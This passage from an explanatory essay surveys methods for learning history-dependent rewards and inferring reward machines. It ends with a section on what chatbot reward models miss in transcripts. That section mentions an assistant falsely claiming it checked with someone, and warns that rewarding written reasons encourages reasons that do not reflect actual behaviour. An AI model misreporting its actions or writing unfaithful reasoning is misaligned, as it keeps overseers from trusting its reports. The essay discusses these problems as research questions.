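Returning a gift ranks highest because histories with gifts and histories with a hand-over both have higher average scores. A network with memory can match all four scores if its hidden state changes when Ann makes the promise.

One of Early and colleagues' tasks has the same structure. An agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, and the state records only the agent's position. The squared error in predicting the total score was 7.76 for a Markov model and between 0.36 and 0.49 for three models with memory. Agents trained with the best design, which also gave them its hidden state, did nearly as well as agents given the true reward and hidden state, and did better on two of the five tasks. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30 percent of the scores at random before this design did as badly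 as the Markov model did with correct scores.

The scores came from a program because experiments with people are expensive. The researchers also limited the hidden state to two numbers, which they knew was enough. *RLAF* (2025) also replaces people, using an automaton to compare pieces of histories, for example by how many subtasks the agent has completed. It provably finds a nearly optimal policy if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores sufficiently. But someone has to know the task well enough to supply the automaton.

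With real people, it would be hard to tell what the hidden state represents. Early and colleagues note that it could be a fact about the world that the state omits, or something in the rater, such as a mood or a bias. A model with memory could learn the peak-end rule as easily as it learns about promises, and would then recommend prolonging painful procedures. The scores alone don't show whether the mistake is following the peak-end rule or caring about promises.

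### Inferring a reward machine

A hidden state made of numbers is hard to read, so other researchers try to infer a reward machine, whose states and transitions people can inspect. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) starts from histories with a reward at each step and looks for *reward conflicts*, in which the same step has different rewards. For example, "hands over the book" earns 0 after a promise and −1 after a gift. Its method searches for the smallest machine that removes every conflict, starting with two states and adding one whenever it finds no solution. The method also finds which steps change the machine's state, so it needs no list of events.

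Many machines usually fit the same data, and the smallest isn't necessarily the right one. If every borrowed book in the data came in a blue bag and no gift did, a machine that responds to the bag fits as well as one that responds to the promise, and has just as many states. To distinguish the two machines, the data would have to include a loan without a blue bag or a gift in one.

Other methods allow for detectors that make mistakes. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, turn each detector's output into a probability that the event happened. Their program then chooses the machine that minimizes the length of its description plus a penalty for each history it fails to explain. It searches for a new machine whenever the agent produces a history that the current one probably gets wrong. The 2024 version worked in small grid worlds, and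 Parać and colleagues later extended it to continuous environments. The method needs no reward for individual steps, but it does need error-free labels of whether each history ended in success or failure.

The preference for short machines can remove rare exceptions. Suppose Ben releases Ann from her promise in only one history. If a rule for releases adds 4 to the machine's length and the penalty for leaving that history unexplained is 3, the program leaves the rule out.

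*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains a neural network to detect events and infer the reward machine at the same time, from rewards and raw observations such as images. Agents using the result generally did better than agents with recurrent networks, especially when the task included things to avoid. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. But Dewidar and Umili gave the program the true number of event types, an assumption they acknowledge is often unrealistic.

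Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine from an expert's policy, without rewards or event labels. The policy is how likely the expert is to take each action after each sequence of states. If two sequences end in the same world state but the expert acts differently after them, they must lead to different machine states. Shehab et al. prove that it is enough to consider sequences of up to |S|·u² states, where |S| is the number of world states and *u* is the largest number of machine states allowed.

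For a robot that patrols four rooms in a grid of 16 cells, with four machine states, this limit is 256. Sequences of nine states were enough in practice, but they gave 414 million pairs that the machine had to distinguish, which took up about 25 gigabytes. The active version starts with short sequences, then queries the longer pairs that divide the remaining candidate machines most evenly, so each answer can rule out about half of them. It needed about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time. In 96.6 percent of trials, it found the right machine by the time the sequences reached length 13, except for the names of the machine's states and events, which behaviour can't reveal.

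This method would fail on the borrowed book as we have described it, because promising and accepting a gift are actions and the method uses only states. Both ways of getting the book give the same sequence of states, so Ann would seem to hand books over at random, 70 percent of the time. For the method to tell the two cases apart, the state would have to show her promise, at least at the moment she made it.

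Shehab and colleagues also assume an expert who takes every action occasionally. If Ann never breaks a promise, her behaviour doesn't show how she would make amends or why she returns books. Wanting to keep her word and wanting to avoid Ben's anger lead to the same actions until Ben forgets a loan. To learn her reason, an observer must find or create cases where the two motives lead to different actions, as Vanberg did when he switched the partners of people who had made promises.

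### What a transcript leaves out

Developers of chatbots also train reward models on comparisons, usually between two answers to the same message. These models usually read the whole conversation and give the answer a single score, instead of adding up rewards for individual words. Suppose Ann's assistant promises to ask before it sends any email for her. If it later sends one without asking, the reward model can penalise this because the promise is in the text. Treating everything written so far as part of the state solves much of the problem with the borrowed book.

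But Ann may have released the assistant from its promise in another conversation, or Ben may have told her on the phone to keep the book. The assistant may also write that it has checked with Ben when it hasn't, and the reward model can't detect this unless the transcript records the messages the assistant sent.

Reasons are even harder to learn. If one assistant declines to sell Ben's book because it is Ben's and another because it found no buyer, a reward model given only their identical answers has to score them the same. It could also be given any reasoning the assistants write before answering, but rewarding good reasons encourages an assistant to write them whether or not they explain its behavior.

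The question of what to record comes up again when a conversation is too long for the reward model to process. Someone then has to shorten it or have a program summarise it. If the shortened version omits the assistant's promise, the reward model has the same problem as one that depends only on where the book is.
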